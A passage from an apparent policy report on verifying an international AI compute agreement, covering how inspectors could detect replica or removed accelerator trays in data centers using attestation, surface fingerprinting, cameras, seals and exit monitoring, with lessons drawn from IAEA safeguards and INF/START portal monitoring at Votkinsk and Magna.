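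Those cameras would miss replicas that a host prepared before the cameras were installed, but they would help against later fakes, such as a look-alike that a technician puts in during a repair.

Inspectors can detect replicas more easily in a working data center than in the Company-1 warehouse, where the servers were boxed and switched off. A tray in a working rack should draw power, give off heat and respond to messages on the network. A replica that drew no power would stand out on a power meter. A host could hide a heater inside it, but could not so easily make it compute. Spare trays in a storeroom are also switched off, so inspectors should probably check a larger share of them, or plug them in and test them.

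### Labels and electronic identifiers

Labels are still worth having because they are cheap and a scanner can read thousands in a day. The nuclear industry has tried to standardize them for the steel cylinders that carry uranium hexafluoride (UF6), the compound that enrichment plants process. The World Nuclear Transport Institute's *Standard for UF6 Cylinder Identification* (2021) recommends giving each cylinder a unique, machine-readable identifier, partly so that the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom, can automate their checks. A similar standard for trays would save inspectors from learning a new label format with each generation of hardware.

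But a label identifies only the surface it is attached to. A number engraved into the metal couldn't be loosened with a hair dryer and moved, though a host that can build a convincing replica can also engrave a number on it. Labels are useful for finding duplicate numbers and honest mistakes, such as a tray listed in the wrong hall.

An electronic identifier comes from the accelerator itself. In attestation, the inspectors' device sends the chip a new random number each time. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and a certificate from the manufacturer ties that key to one particular chip. The host cannot replay an old answer because the number has changed, and an empty tray or a replica without a genuine chip cannot produce a valid signature.

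The host could pass the identity question along to a real accelerator in another building and return its answer. Inspectors can make this much harder by disconnecting the tray from the host's network and plugging in their own reader. They could also time the tray on a demanding calculation, which would expose a replica built around one small chip. A radio hidden in the tray might still relay the simple identity check, so inspectors have to open some trays. Broken trays can't answer at all, so inspectors would have to open every one that the host wants counted.

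Trust in the manufacturer is harder to arrange. If the United States and China inspected each other, Chinese inspectors in an American data center would depend on certificates from an American company. A state that can order a data-center operator to help it cheat could presumably also order a chipmaker to certify fake chips. Taking apart a few randomly chosen accelerators would give some protection against this, but it would destroy them.

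Even with these weaknesses, electronic checks would greatly reduce the work. If a reading takes two minutes, ten teams could check all 25,200 trays in about ten and a half working days. If the check had an 80 percent chance of catching any given fake, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would exceed the 30 percent standard for a single tray. With eight false trays, it would almost certainly catch at least one if the results were independent.

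But a host that finds a way to beat the reader will probably build all eight fakes the same way, which leaves a 20 percent chance that the reader catches none of them. Opening 300 random trays as well would raise the chance of catching at least one fake only to about 82 percent. To reach 90 percent, inspectors would have to open about 2,100 trays, which would take 13 more days. The two checks together would take about 24 working days, half as long as meeting both standards by opening trays alone.

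### Identifying an object by its surface

Nuclear inspectors have a third method for objects that look alike. Uranium hexafluoride cylinders come in a few standard sizes, and many move through an enrichment plant, so an operator might swap one for another. But each cylinder's steel surface has its own tiny, unintended irregularities. The Laser Item Identification System, which researchers developed for the IAEA, scans part of this surface in three dimensions and uses the result as a fingerprint.

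*Laser based Monitoring of UF6 cylinders* (2009) describes a portable scanner and a fixed one. Inspectors use the portable scanner to record the fingerprint of each cylinder that the plant expects to use over the coming months. The fixed scanner then operates in a transfer corridor without an inspector present. It scans each passing cylinder and compares the result with the stored fingerprints, so it can identify a cylinder from the original set or flag an unfamiliar one. Ordinary video cameras record the same corridor, and the video system can log data from electronic seals on the cylinders.

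The developers tested the system for a year in a working plant and reported that each cylinder had a unique fingerprint, which remained readable even under extreme environmental conditions. This is encouraging evidence that a machine can tell near-identical industrial objects apart outside a laboratory. It is weaker evidence that the system would catch a determined forger, because a year of normal transfers tests how it handles wear, dirt and alignment, not deliberate attempts to copy a cylinder's surface.

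Researchers have applied the same idea to other nuclear containers. *Container Weld Identification using Portable Laser Scanners* describes a portable scanner that identifies the weld closing a container, with an accuracy of about a thousandth of a millimeter. The scanner corrects for small errors in how the operator holds it. The method assumes that nobody can copy a weld's three-dimensional shape. In *Coherent scanning interferometry for copper canister authentication and applied forensics*, Neutzner, Fassi and Bostrom (2022) use light waves to measure the surface of the copper canisters in which Sweden plans to bury used reactor fuel. A buried canister is hard to check again, so inspectors need to be sure that the one that reached the repository is the one that left the packing plant.

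Nobody seems to have tried this on compute trays. Trays would be easier in some ways because they stay indoors and rarely suffer the knocks and weather that cylinders do. But their metal is smoother, and mass production may leave fewer distinctive marks. Before relying on a scanner, an inspectorate would need to know how often it rejects genuine trays and accepts copies. If it wrongly rejected one genuine tray in a thousand, a full check of 25,200 trays would produce about 25 false alarms, and inspectors would have to open each of those trays.

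A bigger difficulty is that a tray would still pass a scan of its front panel after somebody had removed all four accelerators. Uranium cylinders have a similar problem, since the fingerprint identifies the steel and not the uranium inside. The scanner's developers therefore planned to combine it with weighing and radiation measurements of the contents. Accelerators give off no such radiation, and a host could make up the missing weight with scrap metal.

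Inspectors could scan the circuit boards instead, or the accelerators themselves, but cooling plates cover the chips and removing the plates risks damage. It might be more practical to scan a seal that breaks when the tray is opened. After testing a tray, inspectors could put a drop of clear resin full of glitter across the joint between lid and body and photograph the random pattern. The host would have to break the resin to reach the accelerators, then reproduce the position of every flake to hide the break. Inspectors could compare a later photograph with the first to check whether the lid had stayed shut.

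Inspectors have to test a tray before they mark it, because a fingerprint can show only that an object is the same one as before. If they fingerprint a replica on the first day, every later scan will match. If they test and mark 300 trays, they can recognize those 300 later, but they know the other 24,900 mainly from labels and electronic readings. Opening a tray for repairs would also break its mark. If technicians opened 1 percent of the trays each month, about 11 percent of the marks would be broken within a year, and inspectors would have to test and mark those trays again.

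## Watching for changes to racks

The baseline inventory stays accurate only if inspectors know about every tray that technicians later pull out, put back or replace. Cameras in the halls would have to record each change and show which slot it involved. The frame rate and resolution they need depend on what a tray replacement looks like from the aisle.

### A tray replacement, step by step

Manufacturers' service instructions describe the work in detail. Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* covers a version of NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, the generation before Vera Rubin. A trained technician first shuts the tray down and unplugs its external cables. The technician then opens the handles on both sides, slides the tray out until it stops, presses two latches to free it from its rails, and moves it onto a lift.

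A camera in the aisle would probably show a tray sliding out and leaving a gap, but not anyone disconnecting the cooling. In the similar GB200 rack, the connections for power, coolant and data between GPUs are all at the back and line up by themselves as the tray slides in, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*. Dell's *PowerEdge XE9785L Technical Guide* lists the same kind of connection for power and coolant. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that Vera Rubin trays also connect as they go in.

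Much of the remaining work can happen away from the rack. The technician caps the connectors, uses compressed air for about five minutes to drain the coolant, fills the tray with nitrogen, and attaches a tag with the date, the time, a name and the pressure. A tray going back to Lenovo then gets a plastic bag, a tamper label and a carton, and travels on a pallet with up to three others.

According to Lenovo's *Install a compute tray to the rack*, the technician fills the new tray with coolant, removes the air bubbles, slides the tray into the rack, closes the handles and reconnects the cables. For its own GB200 system, NVIDIA (2025) recommends a stress test after servicing. The test takes about 20 minutes and would not be visible on camera.

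Many smaller repairs leave the compute trays in the rack. NVIDIA's list of parts that customers may replace themselves in that system includes power supplies and storage drives, which a technician can pull out by hand, but not compute trays. A moving tray is therefore fairly distinctive, even in a hall where people work on racks every day.

None of these instructions gives a time for the part that matters most for video surveillance, from when the old tray starts to move until the new one fills the slot. The nearest published figure is from Dell, which allows two minutes to replace a server sled in an older, air-cooled system that is still running. A liquid-cooled tray on a lift would probably take longer, though not much longer if the replacement were ready. The calculations below assume four minutes. Before choosing its cameras, an inspectorate should time a fast, well-trained team swapping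 trays on the actual hardware.

Other designs would need their own measurements. Fujitsu (2023) instructs technicians to remove a conventional GPU server from its rack by unplugging the power cords and cables, loosening two screws and lifting the server out with two to four people, depending on its weight. That would be slow and conspicuous. In September 2025, SoftBank announced a rack without cables, designed so that robots can install, remove and swap servers (Robotics & Automation News). A robot might finish sooner than a person and might be able to work in the dark.

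### How often to take a picture

Suppose a replacement is visible for *T* minutes and a camera takes a picture every *I* minutes, which is its picture interval. If *I* is no longer than *T*, at least one picture will show the replacement. If *I* is longer and the replacement starts at a random moment, the chance of photographing it is *T*/*I*.

If a camera takes a picture every ten minutes, a four-minute replacement has a 40 percent chance of appearing in one. With a picture every minute, it would appear in about four.

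| Picture interval | 4-minute action | 2-minute action | 30-second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40% chance of one picture | 20% | 5% |
| 5 minutes | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 minute | about 4 pictures | about 2 pictures | 50% |
| 10 seconds | about 24 pictures | about 12 pictures | about 3 pictures |

The percentages hold only if the host cannot predict when the camera will take a picture. Inspectors would do better to make the interval between pictures shorter than the time the action takes, instead of relying on these odds.

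The IAEA uses a stricter rule than one picture per action. In a 2011 equipment manual, it sets the interval so that a camera takes at least two pictures of any item that moves, because a single picture may not show which way the item is going. The interval must also be much shorter than the fastest possible removal. To guarantee two pictures, the interval can be at most half of *T*, which is two minutes for a four-minute replacement and one minute for a swap as fast as Dell's.

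The IAEA's surveillance cameras take pictures at intervals ranging from one second to ten minutes or more, according to the agency's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*. Cameras in enrichment plants take pictures more often than those in storage areas. Gabor Hadfi, who headed the agency's surveillance team, explained that inspectors can detect suspicious activity from infrequent images if moving the material takes a crane. Moving a compute tray takes only a lift and a technician, so a data center should use intervals near the short end of the range. One minute looks like a reasonable starting point, and ten seconds would leave a margin for faster hardware.

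According to Hadfi, still pictures use less battery power than continuous film and are easier for people and software to process. A data center has plenty of electricity, so only the second reason applies there. Ease of processing is still a strong reason, because even a camera that takes one picture every ten seconds produces 8,640 a day.

The IAEA's surveillance systems can also take extra pictures when the scene changes or another device sends a signal. In a data hall, the signal could come from a switch on the rack door or from a sudden drop in a tray's power use. Changes in the scene are a less reliable trigger. In *Detecting Anomalies in Safeguards Surveillance Data* (Gastelum, Smith and Hamel, 2019), software tested on footage from an irradiation facility flagged people walking in and a flashing light as anomalies. Data halls have plenty of people and small blinking lights, so inspectors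 should probably keep taking pictures every minute and treat triggered ones as a supplement.

The interval between pictures matters much less if the host removes a tray without replacing it, because the empty slot appears in every later picture. One picture a day would be enough to reveal it. Detecting a replacement requires short intervals, because the rack looks the same as before once the new tray is in.

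A picture of a technician replacing a tray may not reveal a violation, because an honest repair looks the same. The percentages in the table are therefore upper limits on the chance that inspectors notice something wrong.

### How much detail a picture needs

An image 3,840 pixels wide that spans 6 meters of racks has 3,840 / 6,000 = 0.64 pixels per millimeter. If each rack is 60 centimeters wide, one camera covers ten racks. The front of a tray in a 19-inch rack would be about 310 pixels wide and, if the tray is one standard rack unit (44 millimeters) high, about 28 pixels tall. That is easily enough to see a tray slide out and to tell which slot it came from.

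This resolution is too low to read a serial number. A printed character 3 millimeters high would cover about two pixels, too few to tell a 3 from an 8. Reading it reliably might take a height of 15 pixels, or 5 pixels per millimeter. At that resolution, the same camera would cover only 77 centimeters, little more than one rack, so an inspectorate would need about eight times as many cameras. The labels would also have to face the aisle.

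It would be much cheaper to put a close-up camera at the service station and require technicians to show it the label of each tray they remove or install. With a view 60 centimeters wide, a 3-millimeter character would be about 19 pixels high. Since people can move or forge labels, this would mainly help inspectors match a tray to its paperwork. The host also benefits from the coarser pictures from the aisle, which are less likely to capture the text on a technician's laptop.

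Narrow aisles make even the coarser view harder to get. From the far side of an aisle 1.2 meters wide, a camera would need a field of view of about 136 degrees to take in 6 meters of racks. The IAEA already uses fisheye lenses for wide views, but these capture less detail toward the ends of a flat row. If the lens gives every degree the same number of pixels, detail along the row falls from about 1.3 pixels per millimeter opposite the camera to about 0.19 at the ends. A tray at the end would still be about 90 pixels wide, enough to see if one were missing.

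These figures come from geometric calculations that assume a sharp lens, good light and a clear view. Before relying on them, an inspectorate should have technicians replace trays in the racks worst placed for the cameras, then ask reviewers who haven't been told the answers which slots changed.

### Camera placement and blind spots

Microsoft monitors the front and back of every server rack in its data centers with video cameras, which is good evidence that complete coverage of the racks is practical and doesn't get in the way of work in the halls. But Microsoft uses the cameras to protect its own equipment against intruders and employees, and an inspectorate could not assume that footage from a host's cameras would show the host's own violations.

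Under an agreement, the front cameras would matter most. Technicians pull trays out from the front of a Vera Rubin rack because the back holds the cartridges containing the 5,000 copper cables that connect the trays. Cameras at the back would mainly monitor the cabling, including any network taps and power meters that inspectors had installed.

Even with cameras on both sides, some changes would escape them.

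| Blind spot | What hides the change | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the tray | A closed metal case | Electronic identity checks; opening or X-raying a random sample |
| Behind rows and in enclosed aisles | Racks, panels and doors | Cameras on both sides and inside enclosures; seals on doors |
| Darkness | Lights off or power lost | Battery-powered lights; infrared cameras |
| People and carts | Anything between the camera and the slot | Overlapping views from different directions |
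| Construction | Sheeting, moved racks, disconnected cameras | Temporary cameras; inspectors on site; a recount before normal surveillance resumes |

The closed tray is the most serious of these, and nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. In 1977, when the IAEA still relied on Super-8 film cameras, the IAEA Bulletin noted that surveillance could record a transport cask moving but not how many fuel elements were inside. Even less is visible from the outside of newer servers. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes Rubin servers with sealed front panels instead of the perforated ones on air-cooled servers.

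Looking inside requires an inspection, which can be more or less disruptive. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes several levels of inspection. A visual check is the least invasive and could cover most of a site. Opening a server reveals hidden components but takes it out of service. X-rays let inspectors compare the inside of a component with a known genuine one, an established way to find counterfeit electronics. The paper proposes these inspections for finding secret communication devices, but the same methods would show whether a tray still contains its accelerators.

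Repair benches need cameras for the same reason. The four GPUs in a Vera Rubin tray sit on two large modules. A technician can assemble the whole tray in five minutes, so removing those modules may not take much longer. The tray could then return to its original slot without its GPUs, and the aisle cameras would show nothing wrong. Inspectors would want a clear view of the bench and an electronic identity check once the tray is running again.

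To block radio signals, MIRI proposes sheet-metal walls around groups of eight racks, with doors for maintenance. The walls would hide the racks from cameras in the aisle, but they could also make monitoring easier. Nobody can take a tray out while the doors stay shut, so a seal and one camera at each door could replace continuous views of all eight racks. Inspectors would still need a camera inside to see what happens while a door is open. Its cable would have to leave through a connection that the inspectorate controls, or it could become a hidden channel of the kind the enclosure is supposed to block.

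Darkness is easier to deal with. The IAEA has a battery-powered LED light that takes over if a facility's own lighting fails. An agreement could also require the host to keep the aisles lit, which would cost little compared with running the accelerators.

People and carts can block a camera's view of a rack. A technician has to stand in front of the rack to pull out a tray, so the technician's body and the lift may hide the slot while the tray is being removed. High cameras at both ends of the aisle would usually provide at least one clear view. Reviewers should flag any visit in which no camera shows the slot, since an obstructed view leaves the same uncertainty as a short camera failure.

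Construction is harder to monitor because it can last for months and can legitimately disrupt everything at once. Workers may hang plastic sheeting, cut the power or move whole racks while truckloads of new hardware arrive. The IAEA has small battery-powered cameras for short-term use, which could cover some of the gaps. If the host built one hall at a time behind a solid partition, cameras elsewhere could continue as normal. Once a hall is finished, inspectors would count its hardware as they did at the start. They should seal any existing racks in the construction area beforehand or accept that they will have to verify them again.

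### A substitution that looks like a repair

The IAEA considers cameras most effective in storage areas where few activities could look like the removal of nuclear material. Cameras are less suited to a working data hall, where honest technicians regularly do the same things a cheater would do.

Suppose the host reports a fault in slot 7 of rack 112, and a technician replaces the tray and takes the old one away. If the new tray is a non-working replica, the hall has lost four accelerators. The host could also install a genuine new tray and remove an old one that was never broken. The hall would then have the right number of accelerators, but the host would have four working accelerators outside it that the inventory records as broken. Inspectors therefore have to account for both trays. Sharper or more frequent pictures would not help much, because the video may look the same whether or not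 the repair is honest.

One useful measure is to make the host describe each repair before it happens. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) describes a similar system for uranium cylinders in enrichment plants. The operator files declarations in an electronic "mailbox", with details such as the date and time and the cylinder's number, location and weight. The entries are time-stamped, and nobody can alter them afterwards. Inspectors can then arrive at short notice and compare the entries with what they find.

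In a data center, a work order would list the rack and slot, the serial numbers of both trays, the fault and the planned time. For an urgent repair, the host could file it minutes before the technician starts. Filing a work order commits the host to one account before the host knows whether inspectors will check it, though it doesn't prove that the fault is real.

Reviewers would then compare the pictures with the work orders. A tray that moves without a work order needs an immediate explanation. A completed work order with no matching pictures suggests that the cameras missed something or that the paperwork is wrong. Reviewers could also check the pictures against the manufacturers' safety rules. Lenovo warns technicians not to leave several trays open at once, because the rack could tip over, and NVIDIA tells them to extend only one piece of equipment at a time. If the work order covers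 slot 7 and the pictures show slots 7 and 8 open together, the technician has either broken a safety rule or done work that the host did not report.

A genuine repair also tends to leave records outside the data center. NVIDIA requires customers to get a return number for any component that needs repair and to use only replacements that NVIDIA supplies, so it would have its own record of the fault, the new part and the return of the old one. These records would be difficult to fake without NVIDIA's help. They are less reliable as evidence if the manufacturer answers to the same government as the host. They may also be missing when owners maintain their own hardware, as Lenovo's instructions allow, because installing a tray from the owner's storeroom may leave no outside record on the day of the repair.

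Work orders and repair records can show that the host's account is consistent, but inspectors have to test the hardware to confirm it. They could read the electronic identity of every replacement tray once it is running, and open a random sample. If they opened 30 percent of replacements and always recognized a fake, they would meet the 30 percent standard for a single tray. Each additional substitution would give them another independent chance to catch the host, because they choose trays at random and a host that gets one fake past them learns nothing about whether the next will pass.

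Inspectors would also need to check the old tray. The host could keep removed trays in a locked cage, in view of a camera, until inspectors had confirmed what was inside and whether it worked. A Lenovo return pallet holds at most four trays, so inspectors could do this one pallet at a time. The delay would be a small burden on the host if the trays really were broken, though manufacturers might object to outsiders opening hardware that is still under warranty.

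Seals are most useful on racks that nobody has a reason to open, such as those an agreement requires the host to keep switched off. The IAEA's most common seal is a single-use metal cap, which inspectors replace during visits and take back to headquarters to examine. This seal would suit an idle rack but not a working one, because an inspector would have to come to replace it after every repair.

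Electronic seals are more practical for working racks. The IAEA has a type that sends pulses of light through a loop of optical fiber and records the date, time and duration of every opening. Operators may open and close these seals themselves, and inspectors later compare the record with the activities the operator declared. The seals can connect to the video system, so opening a rack could make the nearest camera take a burst of pictures. If the seal recorded an opening while the pictures showed nobody at the rack, inspectors would know either the seal record or the pictures were wrong.

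A cheaper addition would be a brittle strip across the joint between each tray and the rack frame. A strip 3 centimeters wide would cover about 19 pixels in the 6-meter view, which is probably enough to show a tear. Even if a swap lasted only a few minutes, the torn strip would appear in every later picture. The host might replace a torn strip with a copy, so each strip would need a random pattern, like those on the glitter seals on tray lids, that inspectors could check on their next visit.

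## Watching hardware leave the building

A host that gets a tray out of its rack unnoticed still has to get it out of the building, which gives the inspectorate a second chance to catch the theft, with far fewer cameras. At ten racks to a camera, a site with 1,400 racks needs 140 cameras just for the fronts, but it might have only a dozen doors wide enough for a tray on a cart. Scher and Thiergart describe keeping declared chips inside their data centers as the main goal of inspections and cameras, and a camera at a door checks this more directly than one in an aisle.

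Exit cameras also reveal less of the host's business. They show inspectors what enters and leaves through the loading dock, but not how the host has wired its halls. A host with commercial or military secrets might accept them well before it accepted cameras in the halls.

Exit cameras don't show changes inside the building. A host could wheel 100 trays from a monitored hall into a locked room elsewhere in the building, away from the power meters and network taps. Having few doors also helps only if inspectors know about all of them. Besides the dock and the staff entrance, a data center may have fire exits, waste rooms, roof hatches and removable wall panels for bringing in generators. Inspectors could seal rarely used openings. A monitored fence would give some protection against openings they had missed, because a tray taken out through one would still have to cross the fence.

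### The missile plants at Votkinsk and Magna

The American inspectors who lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk were there under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official US history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, explains why they watched the plant's exits. The plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and traveled in similar canisters and railcars. Their second stages differed in length by 20 centimeters (2.87 meters for the SS-20 and 3.07 meters for the SS-25), and inspectors had to detect that difference while the missile was in a closed canister inside a railcar.

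The Americans had to check for banned SS-20 missiles without entering the plant. The treaty let them watch the exits around the clock, patrol the perimeter, and weigh, measure and image any railcar that could hold a banned missile. Eight times a year they could also pick a missile at random and look inside its canister. If the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year, they would have had only a 10 percent chance of opening the canister that held a disguised SS-20, so they relied on imaging for the rest. The Soviet Union got similar rights, except for imaging, at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

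According to FAS, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the Magna plant each week. Soviet inspectors could handle this traffic because most of the vehicles were too small to matter. The United States had to declare any vehicle big enough to hold a Pershing II first stage, which the treaty set at 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter. Those vehicles had to pass through the inspection area, where inspectors measured the cargo with a tape and a fixed rod.

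The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Americans at Votkinsk used 28 television cameras, while the Soviets at Magna used four. To measure each truck and railcar, the Soviets used a striped pole and the Americans used an infrared scanner, along with a computer that calculated whether a banned item would fit inside.

Most of the 30 Americans at Votkinsk worked for a contractor, and they included engineers, linguists, physician assistants and chefs. At the start, a duty officer and three inspectors covered each shift, according to FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. They worked in pairs and patrolled a 4.7-kilometer perimeter. A team of 30 could therefore put only about four people on duty at a time.

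The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated what the two sites cost the United States, in 1990 dollars. Prices are now roughly two and a half times as high.

| Site | Setting up | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| Votkinsk, with American inspectors | $45–50 million | $10–20 million |
| Magna, with Soviet inspectors | $105–110 million | $20–30 million |

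Hosting inspectors cost the United States more than sending them. It reportedly spent about $100 million securing communications around Magna so that Soviet inspectors could not pick up unrelated secrets. A data-center host might face a similar bill, but it would be small compared with the value of the hardware. At $30,000 per accelerator, a site with 100,800 of them would hold about $3 billion worth.

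### The X-ray dispute

The most expensive device at Votkinsk was CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough for a railcar, which cost about $40 million including development. It measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage. The United States had designed it not to reveal details of the SS-25's motors, but Soviet officials worried that it would reveal them anyway.

The Soviet side had to approve the machine's technical documents and operating procedures before anyone could use it. In late February 1990, with the machine installed and tested, Soviet officials objected to the storage of data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the radiation safety rules. On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile came out. The Americans asked to scan it and the Soviets refused, so both sides agreed to keep it in a building where the Americans could watch it. According to FAS, the Soviets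 announced eight days later that they were taking the railcar away. The American commander had it photographed and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Two more missiles left the same day after only a manual inspection.

Lifflander (2015) calls the first missile's departure a rare low point for the treaty. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both governments spent five days at the plant. The machine was running under revised procedures by the end of March, almost two years after the treaty took effect.

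That delay would be a problem for an AI agreement, since NVIDIA releases a new rack about once a year. If the host had to approve each scanner, the scanner might not be ready until the hardware it was built for was leaving the market. The parties would do better to settle the rules for X-ray images, including who keeps them, before the agreement takes effect. They should also keep the right to open a container, which allowed the Americans at Votkinsk to check the disputed missile even though they could not scan it.

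Monitoring at Votkinsk continued under the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited long-range weapons, but without routine X-rays. According to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, monitors instead measured and looked at each canister and recorded a unique identifier on every missile.

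The detailed rules are in the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*. At least 30 minutes before any object large enough to be or contain a missile reached the exit, the host had to declare whether it was or did. If the host said that a vehicle held no missile, it could choose whether the monitors would measure the vehicle, weigh it or look inside. The check ended as soon as one of these ruled out a missile, so the host could start with the least revealing one. When railcars left the plant only to turn around, two monitors had to go with them, and nobody could unload anything on the way.

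### Why New START dropped the monitors

American monitors left Votkinsk on December 4, 2009, the day before START expired. The treaty that replaced it, New START, had no exit monitoring.

One reason was that the arrangement had become one-sided. The United States had stopped making the missile that START covered, so Russia lost its right to monitor an American plant in 2001, while Americans stayed at Votkinsk. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) quoted a source close to the talks as saying that Russia wanted plant monitoring left out of the new treaty. In Washington, each party blamed the other. A former Bush administration official told The Washington Times (2009) that the administration had left Votkinsk out of its proposal because the proposal would not have limited missiles, so there was no need to count them. Obama administration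 officials told Congress that they were stuck with the earlier deal.

The United States also needed the monitors less. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* notes that Russia was adding six or seven mobile missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s, and that 15 years of START had made American estimates much more certain. New START instead required 48 hours' notice before a missile left the factory and a shared list of serial numbers that inspectors could check at bases. Critics objected that the United States would no longer have an independent count of new missiles, and that Russia supplied the serial numbers itself.

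For accelerators, the critics have the better argument. Satellites can help count a few large missiles a year, but they can't count circuit boards, and one data center may hold 100,000 accelerators. One-sidedness would probably be a problem again, though. In the 1990 talks on conventional forces in Europe, negotiators rejected exit monitoring mainly because it would have applied to European factories but not American ones. If one party to an AI agreement had far more data centers than the other, it might make the same complaint.

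Exit monitoring has a good record as part of a larger system. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the systems that verified the INF Treaty, START and New START. But those systems also used satellites and base inspections, and New START had no monitors at factory exits, so we can't tell from this record how much the monitors contributed.

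### Small enough to carry

A missile stage at the Magna threshold has a volume of about 3 cubic meters. A compute tray 48 centimeters wide, 4.4 centimeters high and, say, 90 centimeters deep takes up about 0.02 cubic meters, or roughly 1/150 as much. Magna's size rule exempted most traffic from inspection, but it would exempt almost none at a data center, because a tray fits in nearly any car.

A thief doesn't need to take the whole tray. The trays in a Vera Rubin rack weigh less than 150 pounds each on average. Each compute tray holds its accelerators in two modules, and one person could carry one module. Each accelerator is equivalent to four H100s, so two people carrying one module each would remove enough to reach the draft treaty's limit on undeclared chips.

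A missile threatens nobody while it is inside the factory, so at Votkinsk it made sense to monitor the exits and let the Soviets do as they liked inside. An accelerator can be used wherever it has power and cooling, including inside the declared building. Exit monitoring was nearly sufficient for that one plant, but in a data center it can only supplement the cameras in the halls.

Commercial operators already try to stop people from carrying hardware out. Microsoft requires everyone leaving a data-center floor to pass through a full-body metal detector, then another security scan before leaving the building. Google tracks its equipment with bar codes and asset tags from purchase to destruction, and uses metal detectors and video to stop anything from leaving the floor without permission. These accounts come from the companies' own security documents and do not include detection rates.

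Still, they show that a large data center can screen every person on the way out and keep running. A module is a large metal object, so a working detector should respond to it. The weakness under an agreement is that the guard works for the host. The inspectorate would need its own detector, or at least a camera that shows both the person and the detector's display. It would also need a rule that tool cases and equipment go through the loading dock, since a technician's toolbox will set off any metal detector.

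### An exit procedure for trays

Suppose a host wants to return four faulty trays to the manufacturer on one pallet. A camera at the dock would show the pallet going into a truck, but the footage is of little use without some idea of what is in the boxes. The following steps, adapted mostly from the missile treaties, would provide that information.

| Step | What it adds to the camera | What it costs the host |
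|---|---|---|
| Declare the shipment | Commits the host to a list of contents and a destination | Advance planning; reveals how often hardware fails |
| Photograph the trays and the packing | Links each tray to a particular box | A few minutes; may expose the layout of a tray |
| Read the identifiers at close range | Shows which tray is leaving | About two minutes a tray |
| Weigh each pallet | Can reveal extra hardware in a box | About a minute; reveals almost nothing |
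| X-ray some or all boxes | Shows roughly what is inside without opening it | A machine, safety rules and possible exposure of designs |
| Open a random sample | Allows a direct check of the contents | About half an hour a tray; possible warranty trouble |
| Seal the boxes | Protects the result of the check during the journey | Almost nothing |
| Confirm arrival | Shows that the shipment reached its declared destination | Access for inspectors at the other end |

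The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice before chips move. A second declaration, 30 minutes before the pallet reaches the dock, would tell inspectors when to be there. Inspectors should choose which boxes to open only after the host has packed them and committed to a list. Otherwise the host could pack the chosen boxes honestly and hide extra accelerators in the others.

The close-range reading matters because serial numbers are illegible from a camera across the dock, and because labels are easy to move, as the Super Micro indictment alleges. A working tray can also identify itself electronically. For a dead one, inspectors have to rely on the label, the photographs and what they find inside.

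Inspectors should weigh each pallet rather than the whole truck, because truck scales commonly read in steps of about 10 kilograms and might not register a small module. A pallet scale that reads to half a kilogram would be much more likely to detect one, provided that inspectors know what the declared contents and packaging should weigh. A careful host could leave out some packaging to offset the module's weight, but it would have to match that weight closely every time.

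X-rays are most useful for cargo that supposedly contains no accelerators. At the exit, inspectors mostly worry that a real accelerator will pass as something else, such as a box of cables or an empty tray, whereas in the hall they worry that a fake will pass as real. Inspectors at the exit therefore only need to show that nothing in the box could be an accelerator. An X-ray can often do this quickly, though inspectors would have to test whether copper cooling plates can hide the chips behind them. If the images might expose designs, the machine could report only the number of large circuit boards, as CargoScan measured only two dimensions.

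Both sides also need to trust the equipment and the records. Under the INF inspection protocol, which FAS reproduces, the host examined inspectors' equipment on arrival, and the two sides stored it behind a double lock that neither could open alone. When inspectors wanted a photograph, the host's escort took two prints with the inspectors' instant camera, one for each side. At a data-center dock, each side could keep a signed copy of the same digital file.

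The delay from inspecting outgoing trays looks tolerable for the host. If technicians removed 1 percent of 25,200 trays each month and sent all of them back, 252 trays would leave on 63 pallets, or about two pallets a day. Opening one in ten of those trays would take a team about 13 hours a month. The worst delays would probably come from disputes, like the one that held a Soviet missile at Votkinsk for eight days. Storage drives may be a bigger worry than delay, because they can contain customers' data, but the host could remove them before inspectors open a tray.

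### Returns, upgrades, scrap and spares

Returns to the manufacturer are the best cover for a thief because they are frequent, legitimate and hard to follow once the truck has left. If those 252 trays a month each spent three weeks in transit, about 176 would be on the road at any time, containing around 2,800 H100-equivalents, or 176 times the draft treaty's limit. The host should therefore remain responsible for a tray until somebody confirms its arrival. START had a similar rule for relocating mobile missiles, which required notice at least 24 hours before departure and again within 48 hours after arrival. The manufacturer's repair center would also have to be a declared site, because otherwise a tray could disappear after its arrival was confirmed.

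Upgrades involve far more hardware at once. Replacing all 1,400 racks, at ten to a truck, would take 140 truckloads out and about as many in. Inspectors couldn't check every tray at the dock, so they should check the old racks earlier, while they are still running and can identify themselves. They could then seal each rack as it shuts down and let it leave as one unit. The host would have to clear one hall at a time, which would slow the upgrade, but inspectors would also recheck the baseline inventory and might find fakes that the first count missed.

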